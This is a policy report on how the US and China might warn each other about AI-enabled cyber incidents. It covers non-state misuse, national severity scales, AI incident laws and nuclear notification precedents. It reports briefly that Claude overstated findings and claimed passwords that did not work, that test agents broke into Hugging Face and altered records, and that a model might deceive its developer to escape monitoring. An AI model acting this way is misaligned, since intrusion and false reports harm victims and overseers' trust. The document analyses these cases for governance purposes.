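Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, distinguishes between AI that lets an attacker work faster or at a larger scale and AI that gives someone an ability they never had. The gang with twenty hospitals is an example of larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes an example of a new ability, a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware. New abilities are probably the greater worry for governments, because they create possible attackers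 whom no police force or intelligence agency had reason to watch.

Showing that AI made a group more capable is much harder than showing that the group used AI, because nobody can observe the same attack without AI. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Recorded Future, a threat intelligence firm, found signs that the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers had set up LiteLLM, an open-source tool for reaching many AI models through one interface. The firm also saw computers that probably belong to the group communicating with servers that host Anthropic's Claude. These findings are decent evidence that the group uses AI, but they don't show whether it can now do anything it could not do before.

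A controlled comparison comes closer to measuring how much AI helps attackers. Sean Tufts of Claroty, an industrial security company, told Sabin that it had recently used AI to recreate six months of manual research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment, which the hackers hit in Europe, in 28 minutes and for roughly $6. Claroty sells protection against such attacks, and its staff are experts who already knew what the answer looked like, so an amateur might save less time. Researching a controller is also only one step in sabotaging it. Still, outsiders' lack of knowledge about obscure equipment used to be one of the main obstacles to attacking it, and if the result is even roughly right, they can now overcome that obstacle for very little money.

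A rise in attacks isn't by itself evidence that AI has made attackers more capable. Tufts thinks geopolitics is driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI is, and says the Iranian hackers have "taken the gloves off". Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, another industrial security company, has seen more probing of internet-connected equipment but finds it hard to say how much of it is AI-driven.

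If AI made no difference to an attack, the ordinary contacts between police forces or cybersecurity agencies would be a better way to report it than a channel meant for AI incidents. However bad the damage, the other government would learn nothing about a dangerous model from an alert about the attack.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua essays

The most direct joint attempt by Americans and Chinese to describe this threat is a set of essays from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Chan, a Brookings fellow, wrote the lead essay, and three other participants replied, including the Chinese scholars Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng.

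Chan starts from price. For several hundred dollars, he writes, anyone can use models that outperform all but the world's best human programmers. He goes through seven ways in which malicious groups could use them:

- cyberattacks, with hundreds or thousands of agents looking for weaknesses in parallel
- deepfakes and misinformation
- phishing, in which AI imitates a colleague or friend
- biological and chemical weapons
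- collecting data to choose targets
- rehearsing attacks against simulated defences
- cheap autonomous drones

Chan finds biological weapons particularly concerning. His list describes what AI could make possible, using hypothetical examples, so governments can use it to decide what to watch for but not to estimate how likely any of it is. He proposes common safety guidelines for models, information-sharing about people who try to misuse them, and emergency communication channels. The guidelines are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker chooses whichever country's model has the fewest restrictions.

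Qi accepts most of this but argues that capability alone is a poor guide to danger. He identifies five dimensions of risk and says that the systemic risks come from their combination:

1. how much AI adds to the attacker's existing skills
2. how far automation increases the speed and scale of harm
3. how hard it is to identify the attacker
4. whether AI combines with another sensitive field, such as biology or autonomous weapons
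5. whether there are gaps in governance, such as weak cooperation between courts and police across borders

Qi's scheme is more useful for sorting incidents than a list of frightening uses of AI. A skilled gang that steals faster with AI scores high on speed but may add little on the other dimensions. A novice who uses AI to tamper with hospital equipment from a country that ignores foreign police requests scores high on several. The scheme can rank cases, but Qi doesn't say how to weigh the dimensions or how high the combined risk must be before it becomes a matter for governments.

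He also doubts that states and non-state actors are as separate as the usual labels imply. Models, data, cloud computing and open-source tools cross borders, and private companies stand between the governments that regulate them and the people who misuse their products. An arrangement between two foreign ministries would therefore leave out many of the people who know what happened in an incident.

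Zheng goes furthest in arguing against a purely bilateral arrangement, by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear materials made it very hard for terrorist groups to obtain a bomb. Export controls and national obligations required each government to police its own companies, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI is cheap to obtain, easy to copy and already widely used commercially, so governments have no equivalent of enriched uranium to control. If Washington and Beijing tightened their rules, attackers could move to whichever country's systems were least regulated. Zheng concludes that cooperation between the two is necessary but "far from sufficient", and he wants them to bring their bilateral understandings to the United Nations.

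His argument is strong on prevention but weaker on warnings. Two countries cannot keep AI from criminals in the 190 or so other countries, but an alert between the two is still useful if they make most of the leading models, as all three authors believe.

The American and Chinese contributors agree on more than their governments do. They all think the threat is real, that both countries have an interest in stopping it, and that the two can work on it without settling their rivalry. They differ over restrictions and membership. Chan wants limits on AI outputs for cyber, chemical and biological uses. Qi's example of a first step mentions only chemical and biological outputs, although he counts AI-enabled intrusion among the high-risk uses. He also warns against broad limits on the spread of AI that would hold back poorer countries, a concern Chan's essay does not raise. Michael O'Hanlon, the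 other American contributor, supports Chan's proposals but questions whether they will be enough while the major powers use advanced technologies against one another.

Chinese state media have covered the idea of cooperation favourably. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, quoted Chan approvingly in the state-owned China Daily. Zhu also reported that Fred Teng, who heads an American institute on relations with China, had called for the two sides to share information on threats to hospitals and power grids. By September, Chan was less hopeful. He said his expectations for Xi's Washington visit were "very low", The Next Web reported.

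### Attacks on record

There is good evidence that criminals now use AI to carry out attacks as well as to get advice. The clearest early case is an extortion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. A single cybercriminal used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to target at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare, emergency services and government. The criminal threatened to publish stolen personal data, and some ransom demands reached six figures, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*.

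A criminal used Claude to search for targets, harvest passwords and penetrate networks. Claude also chose which data to steal, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransoms and wrote the ransom notes shown on their screens. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes the criminal as automating essentially every part of the attacks. This is a description rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the criminal did little beyond choosing to commit the crime and collecting the money.

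A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates, presumably to produce ready-made tools for breaking into software. The students appear to be non-state actors, unless they were working for a government agency. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic says in the report that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals.

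The numbers loosely fit that claim, since one criminal in 2025 attacked nearly as many organisations as the Russian-aligned campaign did. But a count of victims doesn't show how well defended they were, and a spy who wants to stay hidden for a year has a harder job than an extortionist who announces himself. Anthropic also sees only the misuse of its own models that it detects, so its reports establish that such attacks happen but not how common they are.

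Claroty's experiment shows what a model can find out when nobody is defending the target, while the extortion campaign shows what one person managed against working organisations. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents in an OpenAI test broke into a real company, which makes it hard to argue that models lack the ability for serious intrusions. The attack doesn't show that a gang could do the same, because OpenAI had far more computing power than a gang and had left off its public safeguards.

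### GTG-1002 and the share of work done by AI

The best-known case of AI doing most of the work in a real intrusion involved a state-sponsored group rather than a non-state one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points in each operation.

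Outside security researchers questioned how autonomous the campaign was. They complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces others would need to check its account, and some doubted that attackers could get such reliable work from a model that often frustrates ordinary users. Anthropic relied on its own record of what the operators asked for and what Claude did in response, which puts it in a good position to count those steps, but outsiders have to take its word for the result. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had overstated its findings and claimed to have passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

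Even if the estimate is right, the share of work done by AI is not a measure of uplift. As a state-sponsored group, GTG-1002 presumably has skilled hackers who could have done the same work more slowly, so AI may have done nearly all of the labour but mainly added speed and scale. The ransomware seller had only basic coding skills and probably could not have made a product without AI. A trigger based on the percentage of work done by AI would cover GTG-1002 but might miss the seller.

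### The claim about Chinese models

Bessent's claims about Chinese models have varied in strength. On 12 November he said of the French refrigerator attacks, "That was a Chinese model", and called Iranians using one "the worst of all worlds", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. On 20 November he spoke more generally of "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* reports a much stronger claim from the same interview, that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models.

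The strongest version of his claim is wrong, unless he meant only the preceding few weeks. Anthropic's September report describes cases up to August 2026 in which people misused an American model. OpenAI banned accounts linked to the hacking group CyberAv3ngers in October 2024, after the group had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and write scripts.

There is little public evidence for the claim about France. Bessent presented none, and he put the number of shops at 150 when other accounts put it at about 700. According to KJZZ, France's cybersecurity agency cited as clues the hackers' digital infrastructure, a connection to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi, none of which identifies an AI model. An Israeli incident responder said that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand refrigeration equipment, but Sabin reports that Recorded Future has not determined whether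 AI played any role in the European attacks. The only model the firm mentions in connection with the suspected group is Claude.

Bessent may have intelligence he can't publish, and the claim isn't far-fetched. Many Chinese models are free to download, and a hacker who runs one on his own computer has no account to ban and leaves no record with the developer. This makes such models attractive to anyone OpenAI has already banned. It also means we would expect a lack of public evidence even if the claim were true, so it remains unproven and hard to test.

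China replied through state media. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* quotes Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor, who objected that Bessent had offered no technical evidence and said such accusations create a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI. The objection about evidence is fair whatever the newspaper's motives. China's Ministry of State Security had already published its own account of the attack on 28 October. The ministry said hackers had exploited remote management interfaces and forced the equipment to defrost, and it recommended strong passwords and less exposure to outside networks. If weak passwords were enough to let the hackers in, AI may have contributed little to that part of the attack.

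China's foreign ministry took a similar line in a related dispute. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in November that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028, according to The Standard's *Beijing says UK cybersecurity report 'smears' China*. Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusation speculative and said that AI-generated cybersecurity risks need new rules made at the UN, as Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026) reported. Beijing accepts that the danger exists but denies that China is its source. If an American alert began by blaming a Chinese model, the two governments would probably argue about the blame before discussing the attack.

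### Is the maker of an open model a party to the incident?

Even if Bessent is right that the hackers used a Chinese model, it would still be unclear what the company that made it, or the Chinese government, had to do with the attack.

Whether an AI-assisted cyberattack by a non-state group becomes a national-security concern depends largely on who was running the model. When a company runs a model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet, the company can see the requests, close the account and preserve the evidence, as Anthropic did with the extortionist in 2025. Anthropic did not choose the crime, but its machines carried out the attack for a time and it had the power to stop them, so it was involved in a practical sense.

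The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run a copy. After the release, the developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. Treating the developer as a party to every later attack would be like treating LiteLLM's programmers as parties because the Iranian group installed their tool. If someone rents out the model through a cloud service, the cloud company has the records of its use, and that company may be in a third country.

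The developer did decide to release the model, though, and may have known what it could do. Bessent's complaint that Chinese models "don't have guardrails" is about that decision. The complaint is a reasonable subject for talks on safety testing, but it applies to any developer that publishes a capable model, since users can remove the safeguards from a copy they control. The developer is more a witness to an attack than a party to it, and the best reason to contact it afterwards is that it knows the model better than anyone else and may be able to tell investigators what else an attacker could do with it.

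### When a crime becomes a national-security matter

An attack by a foreign military unit is a security matter almost by definition. When France accused Iran of hacking the freezers of 700 supermarkets, its foreign minister called the sabotage "a major attack on the nation's interests", although the measurable effects were fairly modest for a country of that size. A crisis-coordination report put the food losses at tens of millions of euros, according to TechRadar's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir piraté les congélateurs de 700 supermarchés*, and the French authorities described the effects on several small hydroelectric plants as moderate. Much of the alarm came from who had done it, whereas an attack by a criminal gang would have to justify that alarm by its effects alone.

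National severity scales grade those effects in detail, but three features best distinguish a security matter from an ordinary crime. One is damage to critical infrastructure, meaning services that a society cannot go without for long. A supermarket's freezers probably don't qualify, but a blood supply does. Attackers also hit the cooling systems of a supplier to France's national blood service, though people noticed the rise in temperature early enough to prevent serious consequences. In August, an attack that investigators linked to Iran shut down a British power plant for several days. A gang that did either would be a security concern even if it only wanted a ransom.

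An attack on many targets at once can have the same effect even when no single target is critical. If freezers fail in 700 shops on the same morning, the shops may all need the same few repair firms. The refrigerator attacks could spread so widely because the shops used centralised controllers that contractors reach over the internet, so a method that worked on one could work on hundreds. Arab News' *France supermarket hack marks new phase in Iran's shadow war* reports similar incidents in at least 11 other European countries. AI agents working in parallel would make this kind of attack easier for a small group, so AI uplift may matter most to governments when it increases the number of targets a group can attack at once.

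Disruption to important services is not enough to raise a national-security concern without evidence of an attack. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that officials told Congress maintenance and technical changes caused the outages that affected American banks, government networks and air travel in late 2026. Judging those outages only by the services affected would have led to a false alarm during a war with Iran.

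The remaining feature is that police and companies cannot contain the effects. The 2025 extortion campaign hit healthcare and emergency services, but the attacker depended on an account that Anthropic could close. Had the same person used a downloaded model, no company could have cut off access, and the victims would have had to defend themselves individually while the police looked for a suspect. Police work is also limited when the suspect is abroad. Prosecutors in Paris are seeking international arrest warrants over the refrigerator attacks, but these are of little use as long as the suspects stay in Iran. A gang in any other country that ignores such warrants would be just as hard to arrest, and stopping it would require that country's government to cooperate.

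## How serious must an incident be before a national government treats it as a security matter?

A government can warn other governments only about incidents that it has detected and graded at home. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, treats grading as part of detection in its draft update of the American plan for cyber emergencies (CISA, 2025). Officials check that a reported incident is real, then judge whether it is "significant" enough for a coordinated federal response. The US government could hardly have warned anyone in July 2026 that an American company's agents were attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until a week after it ended.

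Cyber incident reporting rules mostly apply to the organisation that was attacked, while the newer AI incident rules apply to the company that developed the model. If an American company's agent broke into a French hospital, the French government might learn of the damage from the hospital, and the US government might learn of the cause from the company. Neither government would know both until they talked to each other.

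### The American cyber scale

The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41, defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" systems or the information on them. The incident is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to American security interests, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

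Federal agencies grade incidents on a scale from 0 to 5, which CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* sets out:

- Level 5 (emergency): an imminent threat to critical infrastructure services on a wide scale, to the national government or to American lives
- Level 4 (severe): likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties
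- Level 3 (high): likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these or on public confidence
- Level 2 (medium): may have an impact on them
- Level 1 (low): unlikely to have an impact
- Level 0: unsubstantiated or inconsequential

An incident rated level 3 or above is significant. The federal centres responsible for investigation, technical help and intelligence agree on the rating, and the government may then form a group to coordinate the response. PPD-41 puts the FBI in charge of the investigation because significant incidents could often involve a foreign state.

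Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in the words "may" and "likely", which officials can interpret differently in good faith. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) criticised PPD-41 for giving no standard method of ranking incidents. It argued that if staff have to improvise a judgement each time, the resulting confusion will slow the response.

The scoring system in CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* partly addresses this criticism. The agency scores eight attributes, including the effect on services, the information lost and the difficulty of recovery. Another attribute is where in the network the activity took place, rated on a seven-step scale from the outer edge of the business network to safety systems such as fire suppression. A further attribute, potential impact, estimates the harm to the country if the affected organisation lost service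 completely. An intruder who has broken nothing can therefore raise the score by reaching a sensitive part of an important organisation's network.

Federal civilian agencies must report an incident within one hour of their security staff identifying it, but the guidelines make reporting voluntary for everyone else. A 2022 law requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report within 72 hours. But the law depends on detailed regulations, which the administration had delayed until May 2026, according to the news site ExecutiveGov.

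The scale measures harm to American interests. If an American company's agent shut down a hospital in Brazil, the best argument for rating the incident at level 3 would probably be the damage to US foreign relations. A government that used a scale like this to decide when to warn other governments could easily underrate the harm its own companies cause abroad.

### The British and Chinese scales

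Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) grades incidents from 6 to 1, with 1 the most serious. A "level 1" incident is a national emergency in Britain but a minor matter in the United States, which could cause confusion on a hotline. The OSCE, a security organisation of European, North American and Central Asian states, has published a handbook on building national classification systems, but these systems can still differ from one another.

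According to the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023), a category 1 attack causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, with deaths or severe economic or social consequences. Ministers lead the response, usually through the government's crisis committee, COBR. A category 2 attack has a serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population. The NCSC leads the response and can involve COBR if necessary. Police handle most of the lowest categories.

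The definitions of categories 1 and 2 describe effects that have happened. Considerable risk to central government or essential services is enough for category 3, and lower categories include risks to smaller organisations and early signs of an attack. If these definitions are read literally, an attack that nearly shut down the electricity grid would reach only category 3. NCSC New Zealand assigns its six grades by potential impact, so the same attack might get a higher grade there.

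The Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* leaves the grading of incidents to the NCSC and law enforcement rather than the affected organisation. This makes sense because a hospital knows which of its wards have closed, but not whether the same intruder is in ten other hospitals.

China's incident reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the main duties come from earlier laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The measures add a common system for classifying and reporting incidents, with four levels: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) notes that a leak of more than a million citizens' personal information is enough to make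 an incident relatively major.

The sensitivity of the data can also raise an incident's level. According to Mondaq's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect*, a leak or theft of "important data" makes an incident at least relatively major, and the loss of "core data" makes it at least major. Even a small theft can therefore be a national security matter in China if the state considers the files sensitive enough.

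In China, operators of critical infrastructure must report incidents rated relatively major or worse within one hour. Other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which must pass major and particularly major incidents to the national office within another hour, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. The national government could therefore learn of a major incident at an ordinary company within about five hours.

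Lawyers disagree about whether China's duty to report cybersecurity incidents covers minor ones. Morgan Lewis reads the duty as starting at the "relatively major" level, while Latham & Watkins reads it as covering any event that meets the definition of a cybersecurity incident, even at the "general" level. If the second reading is right, Chinese officials will receive many reports of incidents that did little harm, including some that later prove important.

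### What the AI rules count

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state government. The law defines four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
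- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The second and third count only if someone is killed or injured. The first can also count if the damage to property is large enough, and the last can count before any harm is done. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

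New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Its wording is nearly identical to that of California's law, according to Zhang and colleagues, but it gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Under both laws, developers report to state authorities, because the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The federal official deciding whether to raise an incident with Beijing may therefore depend on California or New York officials to pass the report on, unless the company tells Washington directly.

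The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses, which it calls "high-risk", and for the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems must report "serious incidents", which are those that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. They have two days to report infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and 15 for most other cases. The word "irreversible" could exclude many incidents, since a power cut that ends after a week is arguably reversible.

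The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also gives developers two days to report irreversible disruption of infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as Zhang and colleagues point out. That should make companies somewhat more willing to report early, although reporting could still embarrass them.

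China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". More detailed guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services followed in September. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. They recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time.

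Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on much larger events. They define an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is close to the worst tier in China's plan for natural disasters and to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack was far smaller by every published account. A government that treated only catastrophes as security matters would have ignored all the agent incidents of 2026.

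The tiers recommended for avoiding a catastrophe grade models rather than incidents. For example, a 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for abilities such as hacking. A model that approaches a yellow line needs extra protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can stop its release. These tiers don't measure how serious an intrusion was, but officials can use them when assessing one afterwards, because an intrusion that does no damage is more worrying if it involves a model that has crossed a red line.

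### Ortega's incident regime

Ortega proposed a national reporting system in 2025 that does not depend on harm. He calls a sector "security-critical" if its worst accident or attack could kill at least thousands of people in a short time. He includes nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, and argues that developing the most advanced AI should also count. The evidence for the older sectors is fairly strong, since the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people. For AI, he relies on expert warnings about biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control, and acknowledges that the systems of early 2025 probably posed no such threat.

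"Security-critical" describes the whole sector, so it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular system or incident is dangerous. For that Ortega proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Before a company releases an advanced model to the public, it writes a "national security case", an argument backed by evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The case might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a novice attack critical infrastructure.
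2. Any event that weakens a claim in the case is an incident. The company must tell a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency coordinates the work of containing the incident if necessary.
3. The agency can then examine the model and the company's records to find the cause, and can order all relevant companies to correct the same weakness.

He illustrates this with an imaginary attack in which someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The company had claimed in its case that nobody could get past the model's safeguards, so it reports an incident six hours after discovering the emails. The agency warns the grid, and nobody loses power. Twenty days later, the agency begins to investigate how the attacker got past the safeguards.

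The practice of reporting near misses comes from older sectors. In 2024 a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. American nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, so a 24-hour limit for AI companies would not be unusually strict.

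The proposal has a weakness, which is that a company can have fewer incidents to report if it makes fewer claims. Ortega recognises this and suggests the agency could review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims are harder to test, and he does not say how much evidence it would take to weaken one, so companies and officials could still argue about whether an event counts.

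The proposal also covers only models that the public can use. OpenAI's July agents were part of an internal test, so the proposal would not cover the largest agent attack on record. He notes that companies could in principle write their cases earlier, to cover internal use. The events of 2026 are a strong reason to require this.

### One intrusion under each rule

| Rule | What it counts | Do near misses count? | Time limit for reporting |
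|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber scale, level 3 and above | Likely harm to security, foreign relations, the economy, health, civil liberties or public confidence | Yes, if harm is likely | 1 hour for federal civilian agencies |
| UK cyber categories | Deaths and effects on essential services, government, the economy, organisations and individuals | Yes, but only up to category 3 | None in the categories |
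| China's cyber measures | Includes the amount and sensitivity of data lost | Lawyers disagree about minor incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for other operators |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; loss of control or stolen weights if someone dies or is injured; deception of the developer | Only for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours |
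| EU AI Act | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; infrastructure; fundamental rights | No | 2 to 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights | A serious breach counts without further harm | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for breaches |
| Ortega's proposal | Anything that weakens a claim in a national security case | Yes | 24 hours |

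Suppose an agent enters a hospital's network without permission but copies no data and shuts nothing down. This is not a serious incident under the EU AI Act, because it caused none of the harms the Act lists. It would probably not count in California either, even if the developer had completely lost control of the agent, because SB 53 covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury. The developer would have to report the intrusion if the agent had deceived the developer to escape monitoring and the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

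The EU code is more likely to cover the intrusion, because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident even if no other harm follows. The developer would still have to decide whether a breach without theft or damage was serious. Under Ortega's proposal, the company would have to report the intrusion within a day if it had previously claimed that its safeguards prevented the model from breaking into real systems, because the intrusion would disprove that claim.

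The cyber rules produce different results for the same hospital incident. British officials might choose category 5 if they saw only early signs of an attack, category 4 if they saw considerable risk to a large organisation, or category 3 if essential services were at risk. In the United States, the rating would depend heavily on which systems the agent had reached. A Chinese hospital that ran critical infrastructure might have one hour to report or no duty to report, depending on the incident's level and on whether minor incidents must be reported, which law firms disagree about.

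Some of these rules might therefore require the hospital to report an intrusion that the developer does not have to report. The hospital's government would then know about the intrusion, but not that an AI agent had carried it out or whether the same agent was active elsewhere.

### Actual harm and potential harm

If governments grade an incident by actual harm, officials can count deaths, closed wards and stolen records, and another government can verify at least some of the figures. But even this grade is partly a guess on the first day. Investigators may need days to establish that an agent copied nothing, and the agent may have altered the records they rely on, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July.

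A harm-based rule also excludes near misses, even though they provide useful warnings. If an agent gets into one hospital's systems and happens to do nothing, an intrusion at the next hospital may still cause harm, and other governments would want to know about the weakness before that happens.

The main objection to counting potential harm is that it invites speculation. Almost any intrusion into a hospital's computer systems could kill someone if the intruder then changed drug doses. Officials can cite this worst case to accuse a rival, or dismiss it as far-fetched to avoid embarrassment. The OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard has this problem because it covers any event that "could plausibly lead to" deaths or other serious harms. Ortega objects that a company's staff may not know whether an attack on a water treatment plant meets this test, especially if nobody on duty understands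 water systems.

How much speculation a government should tolerate depends on how it plans to respond. When an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. Zhang and colleagues report that China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. If the regulators were too cautious, some offices went without a useful tool. A false alarm to a rival government could do much more harm, so it is reasonable to investigate at home on weaker evidence than a government would need before alerting another country.

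It also helps to base the estimate on what investigators can observe, such as which systems an agent reached, which passwords it holds and whether it is still running, rather than on guesses about what it might do next. CISA's scoring system does some of this by recording where the activity occurred. Its estimate of potential impact concerns the organisation, so analysts can prepare it before an incident. Used alone, that estimate would exaggerate every minor intrusion at a large hospital, but CISA combines it with the other attributes. An agent confined to the hospital's public website should therefore get a different grade from one that controls its drug pumps, even though neither has hurt anyone yet.

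## What do nuclear, health and military notification rules show about writing a trigger?

The United States and China would have precedents for a rule on when to warn each other. For more than fifty years, states have written such rules for nuclear weapons accidents, reactor leaks, disease outbreaks and missile launches. Their drafters had to decide what obliges an official to send a warning, how quickly it must be sent, and who judges whether an event qualifies. Real events have since tested most of these rules, with mixed results.

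### Nuclear weapons: the 1971 agreement

During arms talks at the start of the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators found that they both feared accidental war. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that a malfunction, a human mistake or a misread incident could start a war that neither government wanted. The two countries signed the agreement, often called the Accidents Measures Agreement, on 30 September 1971.

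Article 2 requires each side to notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or other "unexplained incident" in which a nuclear weapon might detonate, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. Because unexplained incidents count, a government must give notice even if it doesn't yet know the cause. A rule limited to accidents would let officials wait until they had ruled out sabotage, which can take a long time.

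The agreement also covers events that one side might misread. Each government must notify the other if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. It must announce planned missile launches in advance if the missiles will leave its territory in the other's direction. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, a government "may" inform the other side, or ask it for information, when it thinks this would help to avert war.

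The agreement requires incidents to be reported "immediately" but sets no deadline in hours. Each government judges for itself whether an event could lead to war, and no court or inspector can overrule it. The two sides did have a standing commission where diplomats could argue about wording. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reports that they used it in 1985 to sign a "common understanding" relating to the agreement, although an American official said that this and a companion text on missile defence broke no new ground. Washington and Beijing could benefit from a similar commission, because their officials have described a reportable AI incident in four different ways.

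On 3 October 1986, leaking missile fuel caused an explosion aboard the Soviet submarine K-219, which was carrying about 30 nuclear warheads north of Bermuda. Moscow told Washington at once, according to the National Security Archive (2016). The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986) reported that Mikhail Gorbachev's message reached President Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency reported the fire, and that Gorbachev assured him there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or contamination. The Archive dates the warning to 3 October, but Reagan's diary records it on the 4th, so it may have taken up to a day.

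Moscow said no detonation was possible, so the duty in Article 2 probably did not apply. Gorbachev had other reasons to be open. Reagan (1986) wrote in *Diary Entry*, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect", and the two leaders were to meet in Reykjavik a week later. Some Politburo members worried that the Americans might salvage the wreck and learn from its design, until the head of the navy assured them that the boat was outdated. The Soviets might have been less open about a newer submarine.

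### Reactor accidents: the 1986 convention

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Sweden detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. Gorbachev first commented in public 18 days after the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’*. In September, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

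The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) contains the full text. A state must give notice when all of these conditions hold:

1. An accident involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor or the transport of nuclear fuel, under the state's jurisdiction or control.
2. The accident releases radioactive material or is likely to.
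3. The release has crossed a border or may do so.
4. It "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The state where the accident happened judges its "significance", as the convention sets no threshold by dose or any other number. That state must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, and the countries that are or may be physically affected. It must "promptly" follow with more detail, but only what it has at the time, and it can give an "assumed" cause. Officials therefore can't justify silence by saying the investigation is unfinished. They can mark information as confidential, which should make it a little easier to share.

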